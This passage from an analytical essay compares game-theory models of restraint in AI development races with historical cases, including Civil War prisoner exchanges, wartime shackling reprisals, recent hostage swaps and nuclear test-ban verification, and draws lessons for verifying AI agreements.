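Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate *β* with its rival's.

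The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, both keep exactly level with safety and run no risk. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. The quantity *h* measures the danger of racing and is roughly the rate at which disaster would strike.

- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is an equilibrium.
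- If *h* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are.
- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, only pacing is.

In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1.0. Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no reason to negotiate restraint. The calculation includes only the firms' lost profits. If firms also cared about harm to others, they would accept restraint at lower levels of danger.

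Above 1.0, the danger is great enough that the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing cannot be an equilibrium. But if safety starts out far behind, the leader keeps racing anyway.

Between the limits, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At a danger of 0.9, two evenly matched firms that both slow down permanently each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.34 if both race. But a firm slightly ahead that slows down for a rival who never reciprocates earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. As in the stag hunt, both firms prefer mutual restraint but may fail to reach it.

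Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less speed by keeping level with safety. If *g* rose to 0.75, the limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant danger of 0.9, which previously allowed either outcome, would then be above both limits, and pacing would be the only possible outcome.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

AI firms often use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, and a rival learns of the model only at deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead throughout the delay. Its rival is certain to find out, but both then race at the same speed, so the rival never closes the gap.

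If the danger is low, firms will not pace even with a very short delay. If it is above the upper limit, pacing survives any delay, because each firm would keep to the safe speed whatever it learned. In between, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest delay the formula allows is about seven times as long at a constant danger of 0.9 as at 0.6. The paper concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

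Fudenberg and Koh had reached a less simple conclusion about transparency two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, a firm that stops can never start again, and firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a random delay. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival following in time. Firms may also suspect that their rival will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while with moderate trust, firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can make this worse at first, since a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. If detection becomes faster still, stopping at once is an equilibrium again.

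### Where the models agree and where they part

In both models, restraint is possible only if racing is dangerous enough. In both, two rivals can also end up racing when each would prefer mutual restraint, and slow detection benefits the side that cheats.

The two models differ on how long restraint can last. In Gan's model, countries stop advancing while their compute grows, so the response window shrinks and the agreement expires. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out compute growth and holds the delay before a rival's models become visible constant, so pacing can last indefinitely. If firms in their model accumulated spare compute while pacing, a firm that cheated could build a bigger lead within the same delay, and the agreement would probably expire too.

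The two models also differ in what detection achieves. In Gan's model, inspectors may never detect cheating, but a cheater caught in time keeps no advantage, so more inspection helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cheating firm is always caught but keeps its lead, so earlier disclosure helps instead.

Extreme danger can destroy an agreement between countries in Gan's model, but it makes firms restrain themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's. The results differ because the two models make different assumptions about where danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's, danger depends only on the most advanced AI model, so a second racer adds none. In Gan's, a second racer doubles the chance of catastrophe, so a country that retaliates puts itself in more danger. Whether a threat to restart would be believable depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth.

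People may not weigh danger as carefully as either model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants often chose unsafe development even in the 90 percent group, and no less often than in the 60 percent group. An opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round, and falling behind also tended to encourage unsafe choices.

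This fits the idea that people reciprocate, but the patterns come from exploratory analyses done after the planned tests had shown nothing. The risk also fell on the individual player, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm both sides.

### Promises about how a lead would be used

The models so far treat the prize for getting ahead as fixed, but a smaller prize makes restraint easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing. A mutual pause becomes stable once each state thinks the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with the value of winning. The less the winner gains over the loser, the smaller that harm needs to be.

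A government might reduce the prize for winning an AI race by promising not to exploit a lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest worry that a rival who expected such a threat might start a preventive war. They doubt that AI would make any country dominant enough to threaten others' survival, but note that rivals might act on the fear that it would.

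Under Gan's formulas, such promises could make a pause last longer. Suppose both countries credibly promise that whichever gets ahead alone will leave the other a tenth of strategic control instead of none. The temptation payoff then falls from 3.2 to 2.88, the window they need falls to 4.1 months, and the agreement can last until month 31.8, as long as it would if monitoring cost half as much.

Promising the country left behind a larger share of control can weaken the agreement. Once the share exceeds 12.5 percent, that country does better by waiting than by restarting, so it will not punish cheating. But cheating remains advantageous until the share reaches 22 percent. Above that, neither country gains by cheating alone, and the agreement no longer needs a threat.

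In this example the follower's promise matters most, because the agreement's end date depends on deterring the follower. Patell and Guest consider only American promises and leave mutual promises to future research.

Any such promise has to be credible. Patell and Guest argue that a rival might doubt it because a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger, and because that country's leaders may be replaced or change their minds. In their formal model, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and its rival must choose whether to attack first. The rival can safely hold back if the first state would lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain by exploiting the advantage. Spending money in advance does not make the promise more credible, because a state that planned to break it would be willing to spend the money too.

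Breaking a public promise damages a government's reputation, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country may not care what other states think. Patell and Guest therefore also suggest other measures, such as requiring more consultation with Congress before a first strike, or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. Rivals would struggle to confirm that the models followed those documents and that no secret models existed.

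A more speculative idea is to keep many American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. American developers could use them remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It would be hard to choose a number of chips large enough to deter a breach and small enough for Washington to accept.

Patell and Guest think these measures would probably not reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But rivals are more likely to be unsure about both, and for them a modest increase in confidence might be enough to prevent an attack. A rival that expected to catch up would need the promise to hold only until it did.

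## Prisoner exchanges: bargains kept between enemies at war

Some governments at war have kept prisoner exchange agreements for months or years, even though they had little reason to trust each other and every exchange returned soldiers to the enemy. These cases show how real enemies behaved, whereas the formal models of AI restraint rely on payoffs that their makers chose.

### The Dix-Hill cartel

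In the first year of the American Civil War, opposing commanders swapped captives by local arrangement. Talks on a general system broke down in February 1862, when the Union's secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, rejected a draft. On 22 July two generals, John Dix for the Union and D. H. Hill for the Confederacy, signed the *Dix-Hill Cartel*. (A cartel, in this sense, is an agreement between enemies about prisoners.)

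The two sides would swap men of equal rank one for one. Where the ranks did not match, they would use a table that gave each rank's value in private soldiers.

| Army rank | Naval equivalent | Worth in privates or common seamen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General commanding in chief | Admiral | 60 |
| Major general | Flag officer | 40 |
| Brigadier general | Commodore | 20 |
| Colonel | Captain | 15 |
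| Lieutenant colonel | Commander | 10 |
| Major | Lieutenant commander | 8 |
| Captain | Lieutenant or master | 6 |
| Lieutenant or ensign | Master's mate | 4 |
| (none listed) | Midshipman or warrant officer | 3 |
| Non-commissioned officer | Petty officer | 2 |
| Private | Common seaman | 1 |

One side nearly always held more prisoners than the other, so Dix and Hill also needed a rule for the surplus. Each side promised to release every captive within ten days where practicable, even if it received no one in exchange. A man released without a counterpart went home on parole, and could not fight, garrison a fort, guard prisoners or do any other military duty until his side had returned an enemy of equal value.

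Suppose the Union held 1,000 Confederate privates and the Confederacy held 700 Union privates. All 1,700 would go home, and 700 from each side could fight again at once. The other 300 Confederates could not fight until their side had captured and sent back 300 more Union soldiers.

Each government appointed two agents to draw up lists, attend the handovers and write to each other about problems. The regular handover points were on the James River in Virginia and at Vicksburg, Mississippi. When a side released prisoners, it could free the same number of its own men from parole, and it had to send the enemy lists of both groups. The exchanges would spare both sides from feeding and guarding tens of thousands of captives.

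Dix and Hill foresaw some of the ways this could go wrong. They made the terms binding for the whole war, whichever side held more prisoners, and agreed that misunderstandings would not interrupt releases while the two sides sorted them out. But they had no way to check parole. The Union could count the Confederates it put ashore on the James, but it had no inspectors in Confederate camps to see whether those men had returned to fighting.

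### How the cartel broke down in 1863

Within days of the agreement, the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, refused to apply it to some captives. On 31 July 1862, in response to orders to expel disloyal civilians from Union lines, he declared that the Union general John Pope and certain of his officers would not have the rights of prisoners of war if Confederates caught them.

The dispute over Black soldiers was much larger. In December 1862, as the Union prepared to recruit them, Davis proclaimed that the Confederacy would hand captured Black soldiers and their white officers to state governments to face charges of "servile insurrection". The Union stopped exchanging officers within a week and resumed in March. In May 1863 the Confederate Congress voted that white officers of Black regiments should face trial and death, and left the Black soldiers to state law, under which they could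 be enslaved. The Union stopped exchanging officers again, this time explicitly in retaliation.

On 13 July Stanton stopped the exchange of enlisted men too, until the Confederates kept to the cartel more strictly. Later that month the Confederates exchanged white prisoners from the assault on Fort Wagner in South Carolina but held back several Black soldiers of the 54th Massachusetts regiment. On 30 July President Abraham Lincoln ordered the Union to retaliate by executing a Confederate prisoner for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war and putting one to hard labour for every Union soldier enslaved.

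The National Park Service's *Grant and the Prisoner Exchange* dates the effective suspension of the cartel to Lincoln's order. But *Chronology of the Prisoner of War Exchange and Parole Cartel*, a compilation from wartime records and later histories, reports that Stanton acted 17 days earlier. Stanton gave the cartel's terms in general as his reason, and by then the two sides were also quarrelling over parole.

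Ulysses Grant, then commanding a Union army in the west, had captured about 30,000 Confederates at Vicksburg on 4 July and paroled them. In September the Confederates announced that most of them now counted as exchanged. The Union denied having received enough men in return. By 1 October the Confederate agent, Robert Ould, claimed that the Union owed 7,500 men, while the Union's agent, Sullivan Meredith, claimed that the Confederacy owed 10,024, so their counts differed by 17,524.

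Each side could point to real breaches by the other. After the battle of Gettysburg, the Confederates paroled Union prisoners in the field, and the Union declared those paroles invalid and sent the men back to duty. The cartel allowed paroles away from the two handover points only where the opposing commanders agreed on the place. The Union had also tightened its rules on parole in February 1863, but did not send the new order to the Confederates until May. Neither government had accounts that the other accepted, so either could mistake compliance for a breach.

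Threats of retaliation did work in one case that summer. The Union had executed two Confederate captains for spying, and the Confederates chose two captured Union captains by lot to die in return. Lincoln then ordered the Union to hold Robert E. Lee's son, the captured general W. H. F. Lee, as a hostage for them. The Confederates spared the two captains, and in February 1864 the governments exchanged them along with the younger Lee. Both governments knew which prisoners were at risk, and each could see whether the other had carried out its threat.

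### Principle or manpower

By April 1864 Grant commanded all the Union armies. He forbade exchanges until the Confederates treated Black and white prisoners equally and made up for the men they had released early from parole. In August, Ould accepted a months-old offer to swap prisoners man for man.

On 18 August Grant wrote to Benjamin Butler, by then the Union's agent, that refusing to exchange prisoners was hard on the men in Southern prisons but that "it is humanity to those left in the ranks to fight our battles". He argued that every released Confederate immediately became an active soldier again, and that releasing them all would doom General Sherman's campaign in Georgia. The Park Service adds that many of the Union prisoners had served out their enlistments and would probably have gone home if exchanged.

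If, for example, each side had released 1,000 men, and 900 of the Confederates but only 400 of the Union men had fought again, an equal exchange would have returned 500 more soldiers to the Confederate army than to the Union army. The Confederacy was also shorter of men, so each one mattered more to it.

If Grant was right, the Union was better off with no exchanges than with exchanges that both sides carried out honestly. Retaliation cannot sustain a bargain that one side wants to end. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, Posner gives two ways a rule of war fails, and one is that a state gains by disregarding the rule even if the enemy does the same.

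After the war, Southern accounts blamed Grant for the suffering in Confederate prisons. The historian Adam Domby, quoted in The Reconstruction Era's *Andersonville and the Whitewashing of History*, connects this to a myth of white Southern moral superiority, which starving prisoners to death would have contradicted. The Park Service also rejects the charge. Exchanges had largely ceased by August 1863, when Grant had little say in the matter, and Andersonville, the largest Confederate camp, already held more than 30,000 prisoners when he wrote the letter. Benjamin Cloyd's history of how Americans remembered the prisons, reviewed in The Reconstruction Era's *Haunted by Atrocity*, attributes the halt in exchanges both to the refusal to treat Black soldiers as prisoners of war and to the belief that returning prisoners to the South prolonged the war.

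The dates suggest that the two explanations apply to different periods. The Confederate refusal to exchange Black soldiers explains the halt to officer exchanges in May 1863, and Butler reported in April 1864 that the Confederates seemed reasonable about paroles but unyielding about former slaves. Manpower better explains why the Union was slow to resume exchanges in the second half of 1864. It may also have influenced Stanton in 1863, since the halt to enlisted exchanges came nine days after Vicksburg surrendered. Grant's absence from Washington doesn't settle whether it did.

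Two points remain in dispute. The Park Service says that the Confederates did agree in 1864 to include Black prisoners, and that the Union then failed to do its part. According to *Chronology of the Prisoner of War Exchange and Parole Cartel*, Butler asked Ould directly on 27 August whether the offer covered Black troops and got no reply, and a proposal by Robert E. Lee in October failed on the same issue. Ould said after the war that Butler was the one who had not replied. The Park Service also says that Grant would have accepted an equal exchange and objected only to paroling the surplus. But on 19 August Grant told the secretary of state that the Union should not make "a single exchange" until the war ended.

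Smaller exchanges continued, and in September 1864 Sherman and the Confederate general John Hood exchanged about 2,000 men each. Hood tried to include Union soldiers whose enlistments had expired, but Sherman refused to take them in return for men who would fight. The two governments also began to exchange the sick that month. General exchanges resumed early in 1865, when the Confederacy was close to defeat and returned soldiers could do much less to save it. Grant planned to send back about 3,000 men a week, starting with those from Missouri and Kentucky, who were the least likely to rejoin their units.

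Over the whole war, Confederate forces captured 211,411 Union soldiers, of whom 30,218 (14 percent) died in captivity. Union forces captured 462,684 Confederates, of whom 25,976 (less than 6 percent) died. But the Union paroled 247,769 of its prisoners, many of them at the final surrenders. Excluding paroled men on both sides, about 16 percent of Union prisoners and 12 percent of Confederate prisoners died. Most of the prisoners who were not paroled were in camps because the exchanges had stopped.

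### The shackling dispute of 1942–43

Britain and Germany later retaliated in kind over a simpler question, whether to tie prisoners' hands. During the Allied raid on Dieppe in August 1942 and a later raid on the Channel island of Sark, the attackers tied up some of the Germans they captured. Germany responded by manacling 1,376 prisoners on 8 October. Britain announced that it would manacle the same number of Germans from 10 October, and Germany threatened to manacle three times as many in return. That threat carried weight because Germany held 90,000 British prisoners and Britain held 23,000 Germans, according to the Times cuttings in IBCC Digital Archive's *British prisoners in chains* (1942).

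Britain offered to unshackle its prisoners if Germany would do the same. This was textbook tit-for-tat, but Germany did not accept.

Britain's allies in the Commonwealth disliked the policy from the start. *Bruce to Curtin* (Bruce, 1942), a cable from Australia's representative in London to its prime minister, reports that he told the War Cabinet Australia would not agree to "a mounting policy of competitive reprisals", and that most of the Cabinet seemed to share this view. The Australian government thought that reprisals violated the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, would not deter Germany, and might lead Japan to treat its prisoners cruelly. *Men in Manacles* (Vance, 1995) concludes that the Canadian government, which was holding many of the shackled Germans, eventually persuaded Britain to stop.

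In December Switzerland, which handled communications between the two sides, proposed that both unshackle their prisoners at an agreed hour on the 15th. Britain and Canada did so three days early. Germany removed the shackles for Christmas week but then resumed shackling, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 April 1943 vol 388 cc1657-9*, 1943). Germany wanted a promise that British troops would never tie a prisoner. Britain had forbidden any general order to tie prisoners, but insisted that soldiers might sometimes have to tie a captive during the fighting to stop an escape.

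Retaliation therefore failed to stop the shackling, which continued for almost a year after the retaliation ended. The official New Zealand history, NZETC's *Prisoners of War*, records that by mid-1943 shackling had become symbolic in the camps. German camp officials hid this from their leaders, and prisoners agreed not to mention it in their letters home. By August only Hitler still needed persuading. In November the International Committee of the Red Cross obtained an assurance that shackling would stop on the 22nd, even if nobody formally cancelled the order, and the Allies kept the news quiet. Legion Magazine's *The ties that bind* puts the end on 2 December, but also credits the Red Cross, which suggested that Germany could save face by stopping without an announcement.

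The balance of prisoners had also changed by then. After an exchange of sick and wounded men fell through in 1940, Germany refused to negotiate another unless the numbers were equal. By the spring of 1943, according to the same New Zealand history, the Allies had captured so many Germans in North Africa that Germany changed its mind. That October the two sides exchanged more than 5,000 men each through Barcelona and Gothenburg, after Britain had added medical staff to the lists to make the totals nearly even. The new balance may also have helped to end the shackling, though the history does not make that connection.

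### Instalments and mediators in Ukraine and Gaza

Russia and Ukraine have exchanged prisoners throughout their war, usually in batches of a few dozen to a few hundred. They have no equivalent of the Dix-Hill cartel and settle each exchange separately, often with help from the United Arab Emirates or Turkey, so a dispute over one batch does not put a system of accounts in doubt.

Russia and Ukraine have not always exchanged equal numbers of prisoners. In September 2022 Russia released 215 Ukrainians and got back 55 prisoners and Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician close to President Vladimir Putin. Five of the Ukrainian commanders were to stay in Turkey until the war ended, a condition much like parole. In July 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky brought them home, and the Kremlin called this a breach. Exchanges stopped the next month and did not resume until January 2024, when the Emirates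 mediated a swap of more than 200 men on each side. The commanders' return may have contributed to the gap, but neither government has shown that it did.

Later that January a Russian military aircraft crashed near the border. Russia said that Ukraine had shot it down and that it was carrying 65 Ukrainian prisoners to an exchange. The two sides exchanged prisoners again a week later. In May 2025, after direct talks in Istanbul, each side released 1,000 people, but they still spread the handover over three days.

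Israel and Hamas did agree on a schedule in the ceasefire of January 2025. Over six weeks, Hamas was to release 33 hostages, some of them dead, and Israel was to release about 1,900 Palestinian prisoners. Like the cartel, the agreement set exchange rates. In the first two rounds, Israel released 30 prisoners for each civilian woman and 50 for each female soldier.

On 10 February Hamas said it would postpone the next release because Israel was holding up tents and other aid. Egypt and Qatar mediated, and the release went ahead on the 15th as planned. A week later Hamas freed six more hostages, and Israel held back about 600 prisoners in protest at the public ceremonies Hamas staged with its captives. Egypt arranged a settlement within days. Hamas returned four bodies without a ceremony, and Israel let the prisoners go.

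Small instalments limited what either side could lose from a breach and gave the mediators a narrow problem to solve. They did not settle what would happen at the end. The hostages Hamas still held were its main means of pressure on Israel, and the two sides had not agreed on terms for a second phase when the first expired on 1 March. Israel resumed large-scale attacks on 18 March.

Under a new ceasefire in October 2025, Hamas released all 20 living hostages in a single day and Israel freed nearly 2,000 prisoners and detainees. The return of the dead hostages took until January 2026, when Israeli forces recovered the last body. This time the United States, Egypt, Qatar and Turkey had signed on to the arrangement, so Hamas had some outside assurance to replace the leverage it lost by releasing its captives.

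### A century of compliance with the laws of war

Single cases can mislead, since historians remember the dramatic breakdowns. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, Morrow (2009) tried to measure compliance in every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. The study covered nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, the wounded and chemical weapons. Working from historians' accounts, Morrow and a team of assistants rated how serious and how frequent each state's violations were against each of its enemies, then sorted the results into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high, 21 percent low and 6 percent none.

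Enemies tended to behave alike, with their compliance differing by at most one level in more than 90 percent of cases. That could happen without reciprocity, for example because some kinds of war are brutal on both sides. Morrow therefore used a regression that controlled for the subject, the type of government, the balance of power and the intensity of the fighting, and a statistical technique meant to separate each state's influence on its enemy from the enemy's influence on it. Where both states had ratified the relevant treaty, an enemy's fall from full compliance to none lowered a state's own compliance by about one level. Responses were 28 to 162 percent stronger than where one or both had not ratified.

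After one side's first violation, the other had about a five in six chance of committing one within five days. But the responses rarely matched the original offence in size, and Morrow says that reciprocity in war is not a tit-for-tat process.

Morrow ranked prisoners seventh of eight subjects, ahead of only civilians, and ranked chemical and biological weapons first. Morrow's explanation is that a soldier cannot use poison gas unless commanders supply it, while any soldier can shoot a man who is trying to surrender. The enemy then has to guess whether the killing was policy or indiscipline, and a wrong guess can start a feud. The ranking fits this explanation well, although chemical weapons also differ from prisoners in other ways, such as having limited military value.

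Morrow also looked for retaliation across subjects, such as bombing cities because the enemy had mistreated prisoners, and found individual cases but little sign of a general pattern. This suggests that enemies can let one agreement fail and keep another. It does not directly contradict Chayes and Chayes, who expected the damage from a breach to spread, because states already at war have little goodwill left to lose.

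Morrow scored each war as a whole, so the data cannot show a sequence of reprisals within a war. They also cannot show how often fear of retaliation made both sides comply, since both may simply have preferred to. The scores measure how captors treated prisoners, not whether they kept exchange agreements, and Morrow left out the repatriation of prisoners after a war.

Nazi Germany's conduct in the Second World War is the best-known test of the theory. About 4 percent of its Western prisoners died, compared with 57 percent of its Soviet prisoners. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of the published book, Morrow attributes the difference to ratification, because Germany and the Western powers had ratified the prisoner treaties and the Soviet Union had not. Germany also planned its eastern campaign as a war of annihilation against people whom Nazi ideology ranked as inferior,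 so the lack of ratification can be only part of the reason.

### What carries over to AI

Two governments that exchanged test results on frontier models would face Grant's problem of unequal value. If one country is six months ahead and each sends the other its safety findings on one model, the follower may learn which capabilities are within reach, while the leader learns little. A table of equivalents could correct for this by requiring, say, two reports from the follower for each one from the leader.

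The cartel's table suggests that enemies can agree on rough exchange rates for prisoners. But Dix and Hill set the rates for the whole war, and the value of a returned private changed during it. An AI agreement would need dates for resetting its rates, since a six-month lead can disappear within a year.

Disputes over which models an AI agreement covers are also likely. A government might accept tests of commercial models but refuse them for military ones, or a developer might argue that a model it uses only internally does not count. Black soldiers had barely begun to join the Union army when Dix and Hill signed, and their agreement did not mention race. The clause on misunderstandings did not help, because the two governments had not misunderstood each other. The Union could not have given way without abandoning its Black soldiers. Parties to an AI agreement could name in advance the kinds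 of model they most expect to dispute, though that might stop them from signing.

Testing agreements divide easily into instalments. Two laboratories could trade findings one model at a time, and if either stopped, the other would lose the value of one report. A development limit is harder to divide. Under Gan's assumptions, one successful breakout during a pause wins everything, so a country that kept the bargain through ten instalments would have no protection if the other broke out in the eleventh.

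Morrow's ranking suggests that promises one person could break alone would produce the most false alarms. A large training run, like the use of chemical weapons, needs approval from the top and equipment that only a few people control. But a single employee could leave a result out of a report, and a junior officer could act on a targeting program's advice without reviewing it. A rival that discovered either would have to guess whether the government had ordered it.

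Prisoner exchanges differ most from AI agreements in how easily each side can check what it receives. In the American Civil War, an agent on the James River could count the men as they arrived. In February 2025, Hamas returned a body that it said was that of the hostage Shiri Bibas. Israeli forensic examiners found that it was not, and Hamas handed over the right one a day later. A laboratory that receives a rival's test report can check some of its claims if it has access to the model, but it cannot count the tests that the rival ran and left out. Deployment limits have the same weakness as parole, because each side promises not to use something that it still has. The Union and Confederate armies both put paroled men back into the ranks, and their agents were still arguing about the numbers in the spring of 1864.

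## Nuclear arms control: how limits held and how they ended

A nuclear arms limit requires each side to go without weapons it could build or use. This is closer to what a limit on AI would require than a prisoner exchange, in which each side hands something to the enemy. The United States made such bargains with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, beginning in 1958, and the last one lapsed in February 2026. Each side accused the other of cheating, sometimes correctly, and each decided at least once that it no longer wanted a limit it had accepted.

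### The test moratorium of 1958–61

In August 1958 US President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the United States and Britain stopped testing that day. The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November.

In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would continue its suspension for the time being. Strict tit-for-tat would have called for an American test in reply. He warned that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop testing too. The Soviet Union stopped, and for almost three years neither it, the United States nor Britain announced a test.

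The moratorium on nuclear testing rested on public statements and had no signed agreement behind it, so each government could revise its own commitment. In August 1959 Washington and London extended their suspensions to the end of the year, and the next day the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did, according to Time. On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) let the American promise lapse in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*. The United States now considered itself free to resume testing, though it would announce any resumption in advance.

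France, an American ally that took no part in the talks, exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. Soviet officials warned that their country might resume testing if a NATO member kept testing.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
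| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |

Both sides could detect explosions in the air by using aircraft to collect the radioactive debris. Small underground explosions were harder to detect because the seismometers of the time could not reliably tell them from earthquakes. The Western governments wanted about 20 inspections a year at suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union offered three. According to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023), the Soviet Union resisted inspections because it feared that spies would expose its exaggerated claims about its weapons. This is an example of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

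The two sides had also not agreed on what counted as a test. In his 1959 statement, Eisenhower reserved the right to continue "laboratory-type experimentation". In 1960 and 1961, scientists at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, conducted about 35 experiments in which a brief nuclear chain reaction released less energy than a pound of high explosive. The Soviet Union could not detect them.

On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. American intelligence agencies concluded that it had probably decided to do so in late July, after preparing test sites for many months. According to the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*, the Soviet military had pressing reasons to test, and the West's firmness in the Berlin crisis gave the government political reasons too. The State Department's *Special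 National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) adds that Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. These are American guesses about a rival's motives. Burr and Montford (2003), who edited declassified documents on the test ban talks, stress that officials on both sides were pressing for tests.

The Soviet Union gained a head start by preparing in secret. Its Arctic series ran until 4 November, according to The Barents Observer, and included the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons, on 30 October. The United States answered with an underground test on 15 September but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962. The Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 released 77 percent of the total energy from all Soviet tests. The White House (1961) called the Soviet announcement "atomic blackmail" but expressed confidence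 in the size of the American stockpile. The United States could still retaliate despite being several months behind in testing, whereas a successful AI breakout might leave the other side unable to do so.

Breaking the moratorium did hurt Moscow's reputation. *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy*, sent to the White House two days after the first American atmospheric test, surveyed foreign reactions. Allies supported the test, and India, Indonesia and Egypt reacted more mildly than officials had expected, partly because Moscow had resumed testing first.

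In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect tests without inspectors. They continued testing underground.

### The Threshold Test Ban and the problem of measurement

In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but in 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit. Because nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly, they agreed that neither would treat one or two slight, unintended excesses a year as a violation. Generous tit-for-tat includes the same tolerance for noisy settings.

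Seismologists' main difficulty was estimating the size of an explosion. They measure the magnitude of the shock and convert it into a yield, but the conversion depends on the rock. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site absorbs part of the signal. The colder rock under the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a reading roughly 0.35 magnitude units higher there.

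Seismic magnitude rises by about 0.8 when the yield rises tenfold. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overstate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7, and read a legal 150-kiloton explosion as about 410 kilotons. American agencies corrected for the rock, but they disagreed for years about how much to subtract. The treaty required the two governments to exchange geological data that would have helped, but only after ratification, and the Senate was withholding ratification partly because of the suspected cheating.

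In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, describes the treaty in those years as stuck in "Senate limbo" in a post in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1986 the CIA changed its method for interpreting the same signals and lowered its yield estimates for the largest Soviet tests by about a fifth. In 1988 Congress's technology advisers found the measurements consistent with Soviet compliance, given the uncertainty.

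The two governments then tried measuring each other's explosions directly in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists attended an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists attended a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans' preferred method used an electrical cable in a hole drilled close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments at the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened. A stronger explosion drives a faster shock wave through the same rock, so the speed gives the yield. Both sides also recorded the two explosions on seismometers.

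The experiment showed that scientists from a rival state could measure a yield at a secret weapons site without learning how the bomb worked. It also gave seismologists an independently measured explosion at Semipalatinsk against which to check their formula for the site. It did not prove the yields of all earlier Soviet tests, because one explosion cannot represent a whole test site and the scientists still had to extrapolate.

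In 1990 the two governments agreed on new rules that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December. The treaty mattered little by then, because the Soviet Union had conducted its last test in October and the United States would conduct its last in September 1992.

The 150-kiloton cap had survived 14 years of suspicion because neither side badly wanted to exceed it. Missile warheads were becoming smaller and more accurate, and both countries could go on designing new ones under it. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, the treaty was shallow. A deeper restraint failed in the same period. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration, which wanted tests for new weapons, kept testing in Nevada, and the Soviet Union resumed after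 a year and a half.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

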